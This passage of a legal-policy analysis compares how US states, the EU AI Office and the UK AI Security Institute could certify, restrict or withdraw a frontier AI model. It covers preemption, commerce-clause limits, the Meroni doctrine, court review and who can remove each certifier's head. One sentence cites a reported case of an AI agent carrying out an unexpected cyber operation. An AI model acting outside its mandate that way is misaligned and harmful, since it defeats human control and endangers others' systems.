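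If a federal licensing act didn't mention state law, courts would have to decide which state laws it overrode. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety. It still let California refuse new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state gave an economic reason. If courts read an AI licensing act the same way, a state couldn't ban a federally licensed model as unsafe. People injured by the model could probably still sue. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost an arm after a drug injection won damages under Vermont law, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

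### Interstate commerce

Even when Congress has not acted, the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California produces hardly any pork, so the cost of the ban falls mostly on farmers in other states. The Court refused to strike down a law merely because it changes how people in other states do business.

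*Ross* would help a state defend a licence for models. Developers would object that they train one model for the whole country, so the strictest state would set the national rule, but the pork producers made much the same complaint and lost. Under an older test, a court can still strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefit. Preventing an epidemic is a large local benefit, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse users in one state instead of following that state's rule nationwide.

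Open weights are harder for a state to regulate because publishing them makes them available in every state. The *Ross* majority distinguished earlier cases about laws that directly regulated transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. An Illinois ban on uploading weights would resemble those laws if it were applied to a Texas company with no business in Illinois. California has a stronger position because it would often be regulating what companies did inside its borders, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

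### State capacity

The agencies that receive the reports have no record of testing AI models. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mostly with earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's Department of Financial Services with banks and insurers. A state laboratory would compete with CAISI and the developers for the same few experts, and its staff would normally need federal clearances to see classified material, including the NSA's benchmark.

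Illinois avoids some of this by making the developer pay an auditor, but it lets the developer choose which one. A state could instead hire its own testers and charge developers for the work. Several states could share one laboratory. If the laboratory only reported test results and each state made its own decisions, the states could probably set it up without the consent of Congress, which the Constitution requires for agreements that threaten federal power.

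### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office can already test a frontier model against its developer's wishes. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the EU regime also covers more kinds of risk and harm than any state law.

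A developer doesn't need permission to release such a model, but it must notify the Commission that it is building one, then assess and reduce the risks. The AI Office may evaluate the model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. An expert panel can trigger an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. The panel has 60 independent members, and the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

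The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Before then, the office could only engage informally with companies (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can now require a developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the maximum daily penalty for defying a FRONTIER emergency order.

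For the imagined model, these powers work much like the emergency power in the July FRONTIER text, but with a lower threshold. The AI Office needs a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation, and doesn't have to find that a catastrophe is imminent. But an order to withdraw the model covers only the European market, so the company could keep selling it in the United States, and an epidemic that started there could still reach Europe.

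The office has begun cautiously. In guidance published before the powers took effect, the European Commission (2026) described "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first tool. It does not appear to have ordered anyone to restrict or withdraw a frontier model since. In January the Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualized images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, pointed out that the powers arrived only days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, so the office may not have time for long dialogues.

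### The Meroni doctrine

The EU has its own limit on delegation, which comes from a case similar to the American telephone case. In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, let private bodies in Brussels run a fund that subsidized scrap metal, paid for by a levy on steelmakers that those bodies calculated. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it supervised, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy.

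The Court has since relaxed this rule, at least for public agencies. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to an EU regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in an emergency. The regulation listed the conditions for a ban and the factors to consider, and courts could review any ban.

*Meroni* hardly affects the AI Office because the Commission is using its own power through its own staff. It does limit the outside experts. They can report that the model helped a novice get further with a pathogen, but the Commission has to decide whether that justifies a withdrawal. (The private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe raise similar questions, though they apply detailed rules.)

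The *Meroni* doctrine would matter much more if the EU moved the work to a separate agency, as someone might propose to distance it from the Commission. An agency could probably suspend a model that met listed criteria. But the July FRONTIER text requires deciding whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, which looks like the wide discretion that *Meroni* forbids. US courts would probably uphold that standard, but EU courts would probably not let an agency apply it.

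### Review by the EU courts

A developer has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, but the General Court can order a suspension if the developer shows a plausible case and urgent need, and if the balance of interests favours it. This test is close to the usual American one, and more favourable to developers than the FRONTIER clause that would require them to win before getting a stay.

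European judges also defer on disputed science. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic, virginiamycin, from animal feed, fearing it would breed resistant bacteria, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, lost its challenge in 2002. The court held that the institutions could act before anyone had fully proved the danger, provided the risk was more than hypothetical and they explained why they disagreed with their experts. The ruling is a strong precedent for a certifier that has to act on an inconclusive biology test.

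The courts have more power over fines, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. But they are slow. Google's challenge to a 2017 competition fine ended only in 2024. Member states can challenge a Commission decision without showing any injury, which would have helped Texas in the nuclear waste case. Ordinary people usually can't, because they must show that the decision affects them individually, and a risk such as an epidemic threatens everyone.

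### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the most experienced government testers, but it has no legal power over developers. Like CAISI, it tests unreleased models by agreement. If it found that the imagined model could help with a pathogen, it could tell the company and warn ministers, but it couldn't stop the release.

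The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed its bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice proposed a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but such bills seldom pass without government support.

### What each certifier decides, and who can fire its head

| | What it can decide about a model | Who can remove its head |
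|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Whether a broken duty is worth a lawsuit; can't block a release | The governor, at will; voters choose the attorneys general |
| Illinois | The same, with an outside audit as evidence | Voters choose the Attorney General; the governor can remove the emergency agency's director for cause |
| A state licensing board, if a legislature created one | Whether the model may be released in that state | Whoever the state constitution and statute name, possibly only for cause |
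| EU AI Office | Whether to require safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | The Commission, which can move its senior officials |
| UK AI Security Institute | What its tests found, with no legal effect | The department; ministers could also close the institute |
| Secretary of Commerce (July FRONTIER text) | Whether to suspend the model | The President, at will |

The state board would have the best protection, but no such board exists yet, and Congress could abolish its powers with one clause. Among existing bodies, the AI Office has the strongest powers and is less subject to any one national leader than an American agency is. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments. The Commission's President can make a commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can force out the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

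But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade deals. If it told an American company to withdraw a model and Washington threatened tariffs in reply, the Commission would have to handle both disputes. A separate agency would be better protected from that kind of bargaining, but *Meroni* would limit it to applying narrow criteria that legislators had written in advance.
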